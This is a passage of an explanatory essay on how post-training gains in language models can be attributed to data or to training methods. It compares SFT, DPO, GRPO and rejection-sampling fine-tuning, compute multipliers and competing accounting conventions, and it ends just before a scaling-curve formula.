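# Separating data improvements from algorithmic improvements in post-training

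## What post-training is made of and how progress in it is counted

Post-training is all the training a language model gets after it has learned to predict general text. That earlier phase, pretraining, runs over trillions of words and produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but tends to continue a piece of text rather than answer the question in it. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, a system that reasons through a problem in writing, or an agent that operates software. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining its openly documented 32-billion-parameter model took about 47 days on up to 1,024 graphics processors. Post-training took about nine days, including repeated runs to find good settings.

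The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that since January 2025, capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used, rather than from larger models alone.

Post-training consists of data and method. Data is whatever the training procedure works on: prompts, demonstrations, traces (written-out worked solutions or sequences of actions), preference labels, verifiers (programs or models that check an answer and return a reward) and environments (simulated workplaces in which a model acts). Method is the procedure itself, meaning the objective, the rule for updating the model, the way of sampling answers and the hyperparameters (numerical settings). People sometimes use "algorithm" to mean the method alone and sometimes to mean both. Most parts of the pipeline are easy to classify as data or method,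 but some are debatable.

### The stages

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations usually comes first. Given a prompt and a good answer, training raises the probability of that answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The data are the prompts and answers. Olmo 3 used about 2.3 million examples, and other companies' models wrote most of the reasoning in them. The team collected prompts from public sets, generated solutions with the open models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, ran test cases against the code and removed incomplete reasoning. The training method was simpler, consisting of two passes over the data, a search over learning rates and a merger of two versions of the model trained at different rates.

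Preference learning trains a language model on comparisons between answers. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the language model to score well on it, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that this pipeline must hold four models in memory at once. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and learns from the pairs directly. Both procedures use the pairs as data, so the choice between them is a choice of method.

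Olmo 3 shows how closely data and algorithms can depend on each other. Ettinger and colleagues found that further fine-tuning on traces from Qwen3 32B, a stronger model, made their model worse. But their model improved when they paired answers from Qwen3 32B with answers from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, over 200,000 prompts, and trained with DPO to prefer the 32B answers. So the value of the traces depended on the training method, at least at that point in training. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method, however, because the 0.6B answers were also new data.

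The third stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a term introduced in *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024). The model attempts a problem and receives a reward only if a check confirms the result. The data consist of prompts, reference answers or test suites, and the verifier. The model learns from text it generates itself, not from example answers. Olmo 3 used roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with a language model judging answers that no program could check.

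Training in environments extends this to work that takes many steps. For example, an agent edits files in a software repository or fills in forms on a website, and a verifier checks the outcome. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) describes current pipelines as a combination of demonstrations, preference signals, verifiable rewards and feedback from such interaction. The update rule can be the same one used for mathematics problems. The new part is mostly data, because someone has to build the environment, write the tasks and define success.

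Developers do not all follow this order. *Olmo 3* and its predecessor put DPO before reinforcement learning, while Apertus 1.5, another open model, does the reverse, according to *Represented but misread* (2026). One experimental line of Olmo 3 skips demonstrations, but this can cause problems in some settings. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a model learning to use search. All its queries were malformed, so every attempt failed the same format check and the reward stayed flat. A short fine-tuning pass over a few hundred well-formed traces fixed this, and the reward could then distinguish better attempts from worse ones. Any later gains from reinforcement learning are therefore partly due to those traces.

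Some developers publish scores after each stage, which looks like a ready-made breakdown of where the gains came from. These are the figures that Ettinger and colleagues give for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3, each the mean of three runs:

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
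| MATH (mathematics problems) | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 66.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 |

The table divides the gain by stage, but each stage introduced new data and a new method together, so the scores can't separate their effects. For example, IFBench rose by 13 points during reinforcement learning. The learning method may have caused the rise, or it may have come from the data, because many of the prompts at that stage contained instructions that a program could check.

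### How GRPO and RFT use the same prompts

Attempts to separate the ingredients of post-training often use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, and rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), because both can run on identical prompts with an identical verifier.

RFT is the simpler of the two. The model writes many answers to each prompt, the verifier marks them, and the developer discards the wrong ones and fine-tunes the model on the rest as if they were demonstrations. In the basic version, all the sampling happens once, before training starts.

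GRPO also begins with several answers to one prompt, the group, and a reward for each. It then scores every answer against the others:

advantage = (reward of this answer − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. The updated model then generates new answers, and the cycle repeats. The formula also limits the size of each update so that chance results in one group cannot change the model too much.

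Suppose a group of eight answers is scored 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. If two are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If seven are correct, each correct answer gets only about +0.4, while the wrong one gets −2.6. In both groups, RFT gives every correct answer a weight of 1 and every wrong answer a weight of 0. If all eight are correct, GRPO learns nothing because every reward equals the average, whereas RFT keeps all eight as training examples. If all eight are wrong, neither method learns anything from them.

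Wang and colleagues put this in one equation. Every method in the family adjusts the model in the direction that makes a given token more likely, multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficient is always 1 for supervised fine-tuning, 1 or 0 depending on the verifier for RFT, and essentially the advantage above for GRPO. The methods also differ in the source of the answers, which may be a fixed dataset, an earlier version of the model or the current model. An online form of RFT samples from the current model but keeps the 1-or-0 rule, so the coefficient and the source of answers can vary separately.

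GRPO tends to need many answers per prompt to compare them meaningfully, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question.

*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compares RFT and GRPO on the same 100 counting problems of mixed difficulty, with the same checking program and the same total of 19,200 sampled answers. RFT sampled 192 answers per problem from the base model all at once and kept 7,961 after removing wrong answers and exact duplicates. Only 595 of these were for the 34 hard problems, because the base model rarely solved them. GRPO sampled eight answers to each of eight problems, updated the model using both correct and wrong answers, and repeated this 300 times.

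GRPO also selected which problems it learned from. The base model answered each of the 100 problems eight times, and on 73 of them it got some answers right and some wrong. On the other 27, its answers were all right or all wrong, and such groups give GRPO no signal. Chaudhry therefore describes GRPO's objective as a data filter as well as a learning rule. Although the two methods used the same prompts and verifier, they trained on different text and a different mix of easy and hard problems. Whether to count that difference as one of method or of data is a matter of convention.

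### Compute multipliers and the residual

Gains in percentage points on a test are hard to compare across models, so researchers often convert them into the compute they save. The compute multiplier is how many times as much compute the old recipe needs to match the new one's result. Effective compute is that multiplier times the compute actually used. If a new recipe needs 10^24 arithmetic operations to reach a score and the old recipe needs 4 × 10^24, the multiplier is 4 and the effective compute is 4 × 10^24 operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, calls growth in this multiplier "software progress", which covers every gain at fixed training compute, whether from data or from method.

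The multiplier can vary with the scale of training. Epoch AI cites small-scale experiments in which the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older type of network at 10^15 operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Some progress that seems to come from a series of new ideas may therefore come from one old idea that saves more compute as training runs grow.

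Measuring a multiplier properly requires training with both recipes, which outsiders can seldom do, so they work backwards from released models. For each model they collect an estimate of its training compute, a test score and a release date. Then they either track how quickly the compute needed to reach a chosen level of performance falls, or fit a statistical model to the same three quantities. Scores that rise faster than compute can explain must have some other cause, which researchers have usually called algorithmic progress. It is a residual, calculated by subtraction rather than observed. Economists measure productivity in much the same way, as the growth in output that labour and capital don't explain.

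A residual includes everything that the measured input leaves out. This covers better update rules and network designs, but also cleaner training text, well-made synthetic problems, and distillation, the training of a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, an early small model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's compute. Since the usual count omits the teacher, most of that reduction in compute is counted as better software, even though it comes from data that someone else's compute produced. The residual also includes errors in the compute estimates and the effects of any effort to do well on the particular tests used.

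An example from Epoch AI shows how little we can learn from the subtraction. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. This works out to a fivefold gain in one month, but Epoch AI doubts that the figure reflects real progress. The gap between the two companies could have existed for years.

For these reasons the piece calls "algorithmic progress" probably a bit of a misnomer. It tentatively attributes most of the measured gain to data, though it notes that the numbers may not add up on that explanation either. It offers a more pessimistic assessment of post-training, where public information on compute is so limited that existing estimates do not fully capture the gains. Better compute data would not fully solve this problem, because when post-training uses little compute compared with pretraining, even a large improvement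 barely changes total compute and nearly all of it falls into the residual.

### Who gets the 25 points?

Suppose a developer replaces its post-training prompts, rewrites the verifiers and adopts a different update rule, all at once. With the same base model and the same compute, the new recipe produces a model that solves 65% of a set of held-out tasks (tasks kept out of training), up from 40% with the old recipe. Epoch AI's definition classes all 25 points as software progress and does not divide them any further.

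Suppose the model could already solve most of the old prompts every time, and the new update rule is GRPO. On the old prompts, GRPO would have had little to learn from, because few groups would have contained both correct and incorrect answers. The new prompts are harder, so RFT would have had few correct answers to train on. The team that wrote the prompts and the team that changed the update rule could each truthfully say that most of the gain would vanish without its work, and their claims would add up to more than 25 points. If the old verifiers accepted wrong answers, any update rule would also have been learning from mistakes, and some of the gain that seems to come from the new rule would actually come from better verifiers.

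Forecasters need to know how much progress comes from data and how much from algorithms because the two may behave differently in future. Epoch AI discusses whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up their own improvement. If progress comes mostly from new methods that need ever larger training runs to be useful, a shortage of compute would slow this feedback loop. Compute may limit gains from data less, and Epoch AI considers it possible, though not certain, that better environments would be enough to keep the loop going. The question also matters to regulators. Bengio and colleagues warn that estimates of algorithmic efficiency are highly uncertain and that the compute needed for a given capability could fall a long way by 2030, which would be a problem for any rule based on the size of a training run.

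Rival developers have a more practical interest. A paper can describe a method in full. GRPO is public, and Chaudhry ran it from a free software library. Post-training data mostly stay private. Lambert and colleagues noted in November 2024 that none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, had publicly released post-training data. A competitor that reads about the overhaul can adopt the new update rule quickly, but it would have to build or buy the prompts and verifiers, or try to recover them by distilling the finished model. The announcement of a rise from 40% to 65% doesn't show whether the rule alone would bring the competitor twenty of the 25 points or two.

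## Deciding what counts as data and what counts as algorithm

How many of those 25 points came from data depends on what counts as data. People who write about AI progress use at least three conventions, and they don't always say which. The one-term convention puts every gain that doesn't come from extra compute into a single category, usually called algorithmic progress or software progress. The three-term convention separates compute, algorithms and data. The procedure convention, which appears mostly in forum discussions, also separates algorithms from data, but it counts any reusable procedure for making data, such as a filter, a generator or the design of a verifier, as an algorithm. Only the material that a developer buys or writes by hand counts as data.

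The choice can greatly change estimates of algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) compares GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019 for about $43,000, with nanochat, a recent open training program. Nanochat reaches the same score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, roughly a 600-fold saving. Byrnes, who says he has no experience training language models, guessed that this saving might combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from code that makes fuller use of the chips, and 8 from better training text.

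Under the one-term convention, software accounts for a factor of 100, which is everything except the hardware. The three-term convention splits that into 12.5 for algorithms and 8 for data. But an automatic filter produced the better text, a collection called FineWeb-Edu, as one of Byrnes's commenters pointed out. Under the procedure convention, most of the 8 would therefore count as algorithmic, and algorithms would account for nearly all of the 100, even though the models and their costs are the same in all three accounts.

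### Everything except compute as one term

Most published estimates work this way, including those in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* applies the same idea to released models and finds that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, which models what happens once AI systems can do AI research, uses an even wider definition of software that includes fine-tuning, scaffolding (the code around a model that supplies tools and prompts) and techniques for using a model after training.

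The main argument for a single term is practical. Outsiders cannot tell from the figures they can collect whether an improvement came from better prompts or a better update rule, and even the developer may struggle to tell if it changes both at once.

There is also an argument that the distinction doesn't matter much. AI researcher Beren Millidge wrote in August 2025 that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really data progress. A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied that most of it is, but that it still counts. For predicting how capable next year's models will be at a given compute budget, a gain from better environments is worth as much as a gain from a better objective. A commenter in the same discussion wrote that AI companies find a valuable skill their models lack, build environments that train it, and include those environments in the next training run. Repeating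 this often enough could automate most jobs within a decade or so, even if the models still learn far less efficiently than people do. The commenter gave this hypothesis substantial weight but did not present it as a forecast.

Using one term for both data and algorithms causes trouble when someone asks what produced the progress. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, for example, includes data in its definition of software, but its model has only two inputs to software progress: the cognitive labour of designing better algorithms, and compute for experiments. The model leaves out spending on demonstrations, labels and environments. If that spending produced much of the past gain, the model wrongly attributes the gain to researchers' labour and so overstates what happens when AI systems multiply that labour. The error would be smaller if AI systems could also make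 the data, but that is a separate assumption.

"Data" can also be grouped with either compute or software. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributes 60–95% of gains to "increased compute and training data" and only 5–40% to new algorithms. Data here mainly means the quantity of text, which is grouped with compute because model size and the amount of text together determine how much compute a training run uses. Epoch AI's more recent work counts data quality as part of software. Reading the 5–40% as the share for everything except compute would therefore mix two definitions.

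Whether an estimate includes data gains also depends on the test it uses. Byrnes points out that the estimate behind Epoch AI's older figures measured perplexity, meaning how badly a model predicts a body of text. He argues that better training data only slightly improves perplexity on a fixed body of text, so that estimate left out most data gains. Estimates based on benchmarks include them. Post-training raises benchmark scores but does little for perplexity, so any one-term estimate that captures post-training will include a good deal of data progress.

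Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that effective compute stops making sense for distillation. Normally a better recipe lets a developer reach the old capability with less compute, and a higher capability with the old compute. If a company has never trained a model with more than 10^25 operations, distilling its best model into a small one gives it the old capability with less compute, but it still can't reach a higher capability with 10^25 operations.

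Even the boundary between algorithmic improvements and compute is unclear. Byrnes imagines a company that uses its chips at 60% of their theoretical speed, then buys more chips and finds that communication between them lowers the figure to 40%. Its engineers bring it back up to 60%. Inside the company this looks like a 1.5-fold software gain, but Byrnes would count it as compute, since the company now has more chips and uses them as efficiently as before. Multiplying the 1.5 by the growth in chips would count the same improvement twice.

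### Compute, algorithms and data as three terms

Millidge proposed modeling progress with three terms, rather than treating everything besides compute as one. He acknowledged that he was writing from experience and had little formal evidence. He thought few truly algorithmic changes in the past few years had a massive effect. The main ones were reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and mid-training, a stage of higher-quality training towards the end of pretraining, and he thought both depended vitally on their datasets. He considered new optimizers and changes to network design much less important. He also pointed to pairs of models such as Llama 2 and Qwen3, which have nearly the same architecture but very different abilities.

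Millidge also pointed to how much companies spend on data. They pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions, answers and reasoning, and they build close copies of popular websites in which agents can practise. Epoch AI, which calls his argument the best it knows for the view that data drives most software progress, adds that the labelling company Surge AI had revenue of over $1 billion and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data-related costs. This spending shows that the companies value the data, but not how much capability each dollar buys, and the same companies also pay researchers a great deal.

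Millidge suggested training an old and a new recipe on old and new data, with compute fixed, to see where the gains come from. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) reports such an experiment for pretraining, which crossed model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. At a budget of 10^19 operations, better text improved compute efficiency 12-fold and better recipes improved it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so adding them up explained 88% of the variation in scores.

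That result supports the three-term convention, at least in pretraining, where an experimenter can freely swap the text collection and the network design independently of each other. However, the scale was tiny by current standards, and the scores came from ten fairly easy benchmarks. According to the write-up, the 3.7 also isn't the full value of model research, because much of that research makes larger training runs possible. A comparison at a small fixed budget can't measure that benefit.

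The three-way split predates the debate about language models. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* used about a hundred computer vision models to divide progress in image classification among algorithms, compute and data. Defining algorithms narrowly also gives much smaller growth rates. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates algorithmic progress at about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size are fixed, compared with the six-fold yearly gain for everything except compute. The two figures rest on different evidence, so dividing one by the other does not give a valid measure of data progress.

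Three terms may also be too few. Byrnes uses five categories: the core learning algorithm, techniques that let a model handle long texts, optimizations for particular hardware, data, and changes that he thinks can't be expressed as efficiency gains. The last category includes RLHF, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which make up much of post-training. A commenter objected that a small model with these techniques can match a larger base model without them, so they do save compute in the ordinary sense.

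The same commenter made a more damaging point about dividing the credit. Training tasks with checkable answers were useless for reinforcement learning until someone invented a way to learn from them, and that method needs the tasks, so it is hard to say which contributed more to the progress. Millidge partly concedes this when he says that reinforcement learning began to work in part because better data had made models good enough to earn some reward at the start.

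*Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a post in Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, compares two ways of improving a model's mathematics scores. Fine-tuning on up to 14.3 million worked examples raised the scores, but reinforcement learning on just a few thousand prompts can far surpass that result. The second approach changes the data as well as the algorithm, because the developer discards millions of solutions and adds a verifier. The post also suggests that the base model had already picked up most of the ability in pretraining and that reinforcement learning drew it out. If so, some of the improvement is due to pretraining rather than to the prompts or the update rule.

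When a developer has published little, whether someone classes a gain as data or algorithm can depend on what they already believe. One commenter gave Byrnes an example that involved no distillation or synthetic data. Two model families from 2023 matched the score of DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, with about a tenth of the compute. The commenter took this as a gain from algorithms, though nothing in the Gopher paper obviously explained it. Byrnes replied that Gopher trained on about 20 times as much text from books, and that better data and better-tuned settings were both viable explanations. Fogelson, a co-author of the experiments on how the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, warned against drawing grand conclusions from work like this, because many specific changes lead to many specific differences in capability, and it is hard to count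 them in the same units.

### Procedures on one side, stock on the other

A forum commenter disagreed with Byrnes's decision to count synthetic data as data, arguing that better synthetic data comes from better algorithms and is therefore an algorithmic improvement. The commenter's example was AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which generated all its training games by playing against itself. It would be odd to credit its success to data collection. Much of modern post-training, including GRPO and RFT, similarly generates its own training data.

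Another commenter listed algorithmic innovations in the open models DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2. The list included GRPO, which nobody would dispute, as well as rule-based rewards and the use of a language model to rephrase training text. Byrnes revised his post in response and classified the rephrasing as data. Both classifications are defensible. Rephrasing can count as data because the model trains on the rephrased text, or as an algorithm because the program that rephrases it works on any text.

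In *What is data quality?*, Xie gives a more careful basis for the procedure convention, although he does not set out to defend it. He assigns quality to the process that generates data, and measures it by the average score of models trained on datasets drawn from that process. Quality can't belong to single examples, because if the best document on the web had a million copies, a developer who picked the million best documents would get one document repeated a million times. He also doesn't want to assign it to a particular dataset, because the score would then depend partly on luck in the sampling. The process can include rules, such as filtering more strictly when the compute budget is small. The process is also all that a developer controls, and it looks much more like an algorithm than a set of documents does.

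Xie's definition also makes it harder to separate the three terms cleanly. The score depends on the model, the compute budget, the training procedure and the tasks, so quality has no value until all of these are fixed. In post-training, good data can stop being good when the training setup changes, as happened with the answers from Qwen3 32B that Olmo 3's developers tried in two stages.

Lambert's view is harder to place. A section heading in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025) reads "data research is the foundation of algorithmic AI progress". He argues that post-training has used the same loss functions forever, and that developers improve quickly through clever distillation from bigger models. The claim about loss functions is exaggerated, since *DeepSeekMath* had introduced GRPO a year earlier, but his broader point is that research consists largely of looking at data,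 building intuitions and trying things. He also repeats the slogan that is the title of Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*, though even that article acknowledges that researchers keep finding tricks to make better use of the data they have.

Lambert's heading places data research inside algorithmic progress, which fits the procedure convention, but one of his own examples does not fit it. While building Tülu 3, his team found that a small set of synthetic data for instruction following also improved mathematics and reasoning. He describes this as a lucky find, not something that anyone could keep improving step by step. The program that wrote the examples is reusable, but the unexpected benefit to mathematics and reasoning is a fact about this particular set.

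Distillation causes a different problem. A commenter told Byrnes that distillation was a one-off algorithmic gain, because once every small model learns from a larger one, the small models improve only as fast as the large ones do. Byrnes asked him to fix the size of the small model at 50 billion parameters. Distilling Claude Opus 4.5 should then give a better model than distilling the older Claude Opus 3.5 with the same procedure. The commenter agreed that this gain came largely from data, with a possible exception for synthetic reasoning traces. The procedure convention does not classify this gain well, because the procedure did not change and nobody bought a new dataset or wrote one by hand. The improvement came from the teacher, which is itself a product of compute, algorithms and data.

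In the long run, as companies hand more of the work to AI systems, reusable procedures will produce more of the training material, and the stock will shrink as a share of the total. The data term would then fall towards zero, even though models would depend on their training material as much as ever.

### Ten borderline items

The table below applies each convention to ten things that developers change in post-training. The three-term convention uses the previous section's division between data and method, with "algorithm" meaning the method alone. For the procedure convention, the test is whether a developer could reuse the thing on a new subject without buying or writing new material.

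| Item | One term | Three terms | Procedure and stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | Software | Data | Data |
| Prompts curated by pass rate | Software | Data | Selection rule: algorithm. Original pool: data |
| Traces from a stronger model | Software, usually without the teacher's compute | Data | Prompting and filtering steps: algorithm. The teacher's ability: no clear place |
| Traces from the model itself | Software; the sampling uses compute | Data in RFT, algorithm in GRPO | Algorithm |
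| Verifier code | Software | Data | General checker: algorithm. Tests for a single task: data |
| Cloned websites | Software | Data | Data, but a reusable cloning tool is algorithm |
| Curricula (the order of the prompts) | Software | Data if the file fixes the order, algorithm if the training program does | Algorithm |
| Skipping prompts during training | Software | Algorithm | Algorithm |
| Reward models | Software; training them uses compute | Data | Training procedure: algorithm. People's preference labels: data |
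| Environments written by AI | Software; writing them uses compute | Data | Algorithm, apart from any hand-written examples |

The advantage of the one-term column is that two people who use it will rarely disagree about an item, except over the compute used to make that item.

A weakness of the three-term column is that it can count filtering prompts by pass rate as a change of data or a change of algorithm, depending on how the filtering is done. For example, 27 of Chaudhry's 100 counting problems gave GRPO no signal at the start. A developer could delete them from the file, which would be a change of data, or have the training program skip any problem with a pass rate of 0% or 100%, as GRPO in effect does, which would be a change of algorithm. At the first step the model learns from the same 73 problems either way. Later the cases diverge, because a program that keeps checking pass rates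 can bring back a skipped problem once the model starts to solve it, but it can't bring back a deleted one.

Traces generated by the model itself are also hard to classify. Basic RFT stores them in a file like any other dataset, but GRPO keeps generating new ones during training, and most people would call those part of the algorithm. Online RFT falls between the two. A developer can avoid the question by using "data" only for the prompts and verifier, which RFT and GRPO share, and reporting separately where the traces came from.

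Reward models are probably the most debatable row. They do the job of a verifier, so the three-term rule counts them as data. But a reward model is also a neural network with its own objective, hyperparameters and training data. If a company gets a better reward model by collecting more preference labels, calling that a data gain seems right. If it keeps the same labels and trains the reward model better, the rule still counts this as a data gain, because only the language model's source of reward has changed. The team that improved the training could reasonably call it an algorithmic gain instead.

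Byrnes tentatively lists the order of training examples among the data improvements, while the procedure convention counts a schedule as algorithm because it works with any set of prompts. The conventions differ even more on environments written by AI. A generator that turns any software repository into a set of tasks might produce ten thousand environments. The three-term convention counts these as an enormous increase in data, while the procedure convention counts the generator as one algorithm that ran for a long time. Anyone comparing two companies' claims about "data progress" would benefit from first checking how each classified its generators.

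### Which question each convention suits

For a short-range forecast of total capability, a single term for software progress is usually enough, because if compute and software have both grown steadily, a forecaster can extend both trends for a year or two without separating data from algorithms. This breaks down if the ingredients of software progress run out at different times. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) says it is quite plausible that much of the measured "algorithmic progress" is better data. It divides possible data shortages into quantity (more of the same), quality (better demonstrations of the same skills) and coverage (skills that the data doesn't yet show). It argues that developers have so far raised quality mostly by drawing on human experts and human-built software. To go beyond the best people, AI systems would have to construct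 better data from scratch, which should be harder. Forethought expects this to slow progress without stopping it from accelerating. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026) reports a more sceptical view from Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, who thinks that an AI system needs a great deal of data just to master the research process.

So a longer forecast requires knowing how much of the past gain came from human material and how much from procedures that AI systems could run and improve. The three-term convention doesn't separate these, because it counts both expert demonstrations and automatic filters as data. Ryan Greenblatt, cited in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, noted that many past improvements in pretraining text look like something automated researchers could find by testing, for example by training on different data and checking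 the results. A forecaster who treats all data progress as slow and expensive would miss this. The procedure convention is better at separating human material from automatable procedures, but it requires information that companies rarely publish.

Questions about catching up with a rival need all three terms, because the answer depends on what the rival can obtain. *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026) argues that data is easier to copy than methods, nearly the opposite of the usual view that methods spread and data stays private. Anyone can distil data through a public API, but nobody can extract hyperparameters and small training tricks that way. The paper also argues that open models lag the best closed ones by only about four months, which suggests that data is the main driver.

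That inference is weaker than it looks. Epoch AI cautions that distillation does not fully explain how Chinese companies are catching up with American ones. They would also catch up quickly if the important methods were public, as GRPO is, or if rival teams found the same tricks independently. And an API provides answers, but not the verifier that checked them or the environment in which the model practised. A competitor would learn most by asking of each of the ten items whether it could read about it, buy it, distil it or rebuild it. For example, it could easily rebuild cloned websites, but not a private set of tests for another company's own software.

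The procedure convention works well for assigning research credit. Designing a filter, or a generator that writes good tests for any program, is the same kind of work as designing an update rule, and other people can build on it in the same way. A three-term split counts that work as data, along with labels bought from labelling companies. The procedure convention is less fair to experts. A mathematician who writes a thousand careful solutions has produced stock and gets no research credit, while someone who writes a program to make a thousand variations of them gets credit. The convention also can't settle the dispute between the team that wrote the harder prompts and the team that switched to GRPO.

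## Choosing a unit for the gain

After sorting changes into data and method, a developer still needs a unit to measure how much each one contributed. The overhauled recipe that raised a score from 40% to 65% gained 25 benchmark points, but its developer could also state the gain as a compute multiplier or as a change in the parameters of a curve fitted to the whole training run. A claim that new data helped more than a new update rule may be true in one unit and false in another.

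### Benchmark points

Developers observe benchmark points directly, and the other units are derived from them. But a point doesn't always represent the same amount of improvement. During Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage, the model gained 13 points on IFBench but fewer than three on MATH, where it already scored above 92 and had little room to improve. Epoch AI adds that benchmarks saturate too quickly to track long-run trends, and that developers can tune models to do well on a test without a matching improvement in ordinary use.

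New data often target a particular skill, so the choice of benchmark can largely determine whether data or method looks more important. For example, training on prompts full of checkable instructions might add many points on IFBench and none on a programming test, while a better update rule might add two points on both.

### Compute-equivalent gain

In 2023, before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards became common, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common currency. They wanted to know how a ten-point gain on a mathematics benchmark compares with a ten-point gain on a multiple-choice knowledge test. Their answer was to ask how much extra training compute would have bought the same improvement, which they called the compute-equivalent gain. The calculation has four steps:

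1. Train a model with compute C and measure its score.
2. Apply the technique, such as fine-tuning on a new dataset, and measure the higher score.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that a model without the technique would need to reach that higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Compute here means pretraining compute, which both models should use as efficiently as possible. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a closely related measure for agents that learn by trial and error, called intrinsic performance, which is the minimum training compute needed to match a given agent.

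Davidson and colleagues estimated gains from published results and ran no experiments of their own. They looked for small models that used a technique and beat larger models that didn't. For example, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier that picked the best of 100 answers did better on school mathematics problems than a 175-billion-parameter model without one. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain from the verifier was more than 26. When no such pair existed, they sometimes interpolated. Checking each reasoning step instead of only the final answer improved another verifier's results by 8 points, in a setting where 200 times as much compute added 20 points. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, the gain is 200^(8/20), or about 8.

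Epoch AI's summary of the study, published under the same title, gives a typical range of 5 to 30 times for a single technique. The range covers more than post-training, because the techniques also included prompting, tools and scaffolding, and it does not separate data from method. For example, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, combined new human demonstrations and preference labels with a new training procedure, and has a single figure for the combination. That figure is above 3,900 when people judge how well the model follows instructions, which is close to what the training optimised, but many standard language tests showed no gain.

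The gain also depends on the base model. Using Google's PaLM models, Davidson and colleagues first estimated the gain from chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, at about 9 on several benchmarks. When they repeated the estimate with another family of models, they got between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. One reason is that the largest PaLM model was trained on too little text for its size, so extra compute had improved performance less than it should have, which made prompting look better by comparison. The second set of tests was also less mathematical.

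On the eighth test, a larger model in the second family did worse than a smaller one, and the calculated gain was 0.05. Taken literally, this would mean that step-by-step reasoning wasted 95% of the compute, though it had raised the larger model's score by more than ten points. The calculation overstates the gain when extra compute helps the baseline only a little, because the ratio then mostly reflects how little the compute helps. On one mathematics benchmark, a straight-line fit gave a gain of 1.2 million for fine-tuning on scientific papers combined with majority voting. Davidson and colleagues considered some of these estimates implausibly high, and they warn that researchers may favour benchmarks on which the baseline is weak.

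### Why training loss fails when the data change

Training loss seems to avoid the problem of choosing a benchmark. In fine-tuning, it measures how badly the model predicts the next token of its training text, so lower is better. It works well for comparing methods on the same text, because a given loss then means the same thing for each method. For example, Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* measured how much compute a small version of GPT-2 needed, with and without each algorithmic improvement, to reach the same loss on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

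Changing the data also changes the scale of the loss. Suppose a developer replaces a thousand solutions by mathematicians with a thousand that a language model wrote in a uniform style. The loss will probably fall, because uniform text is easier to predict, even if the model learns less mathematics from it. The developer could instead measure both models' loss on text that neither trained on, but this has the problem Byrnes raised about perplexity, which misses most of the benefit of better data.

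In reinforcement learning, the loss is an even less informative measure of improvement. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within each group, so its objective starts each update at about zero whether the model got two of eight answers right or seven. The average reward on the training prompts is more informative, but it falls with harder prompts even if the model hasn't become worse. Comparing two datasets therefore requires a score on a fixed set of tasks.

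### The ScaleRL curve

Even on a fixed test, a higher score can have several causes. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, point out that it may come from a higher ceiling, better efficiency or a change in what the evaluation measures, and that these are different claims. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, offer a way to separate ceiling from efficiency. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour) on reinforcement learning runs and fitted this curve to them:

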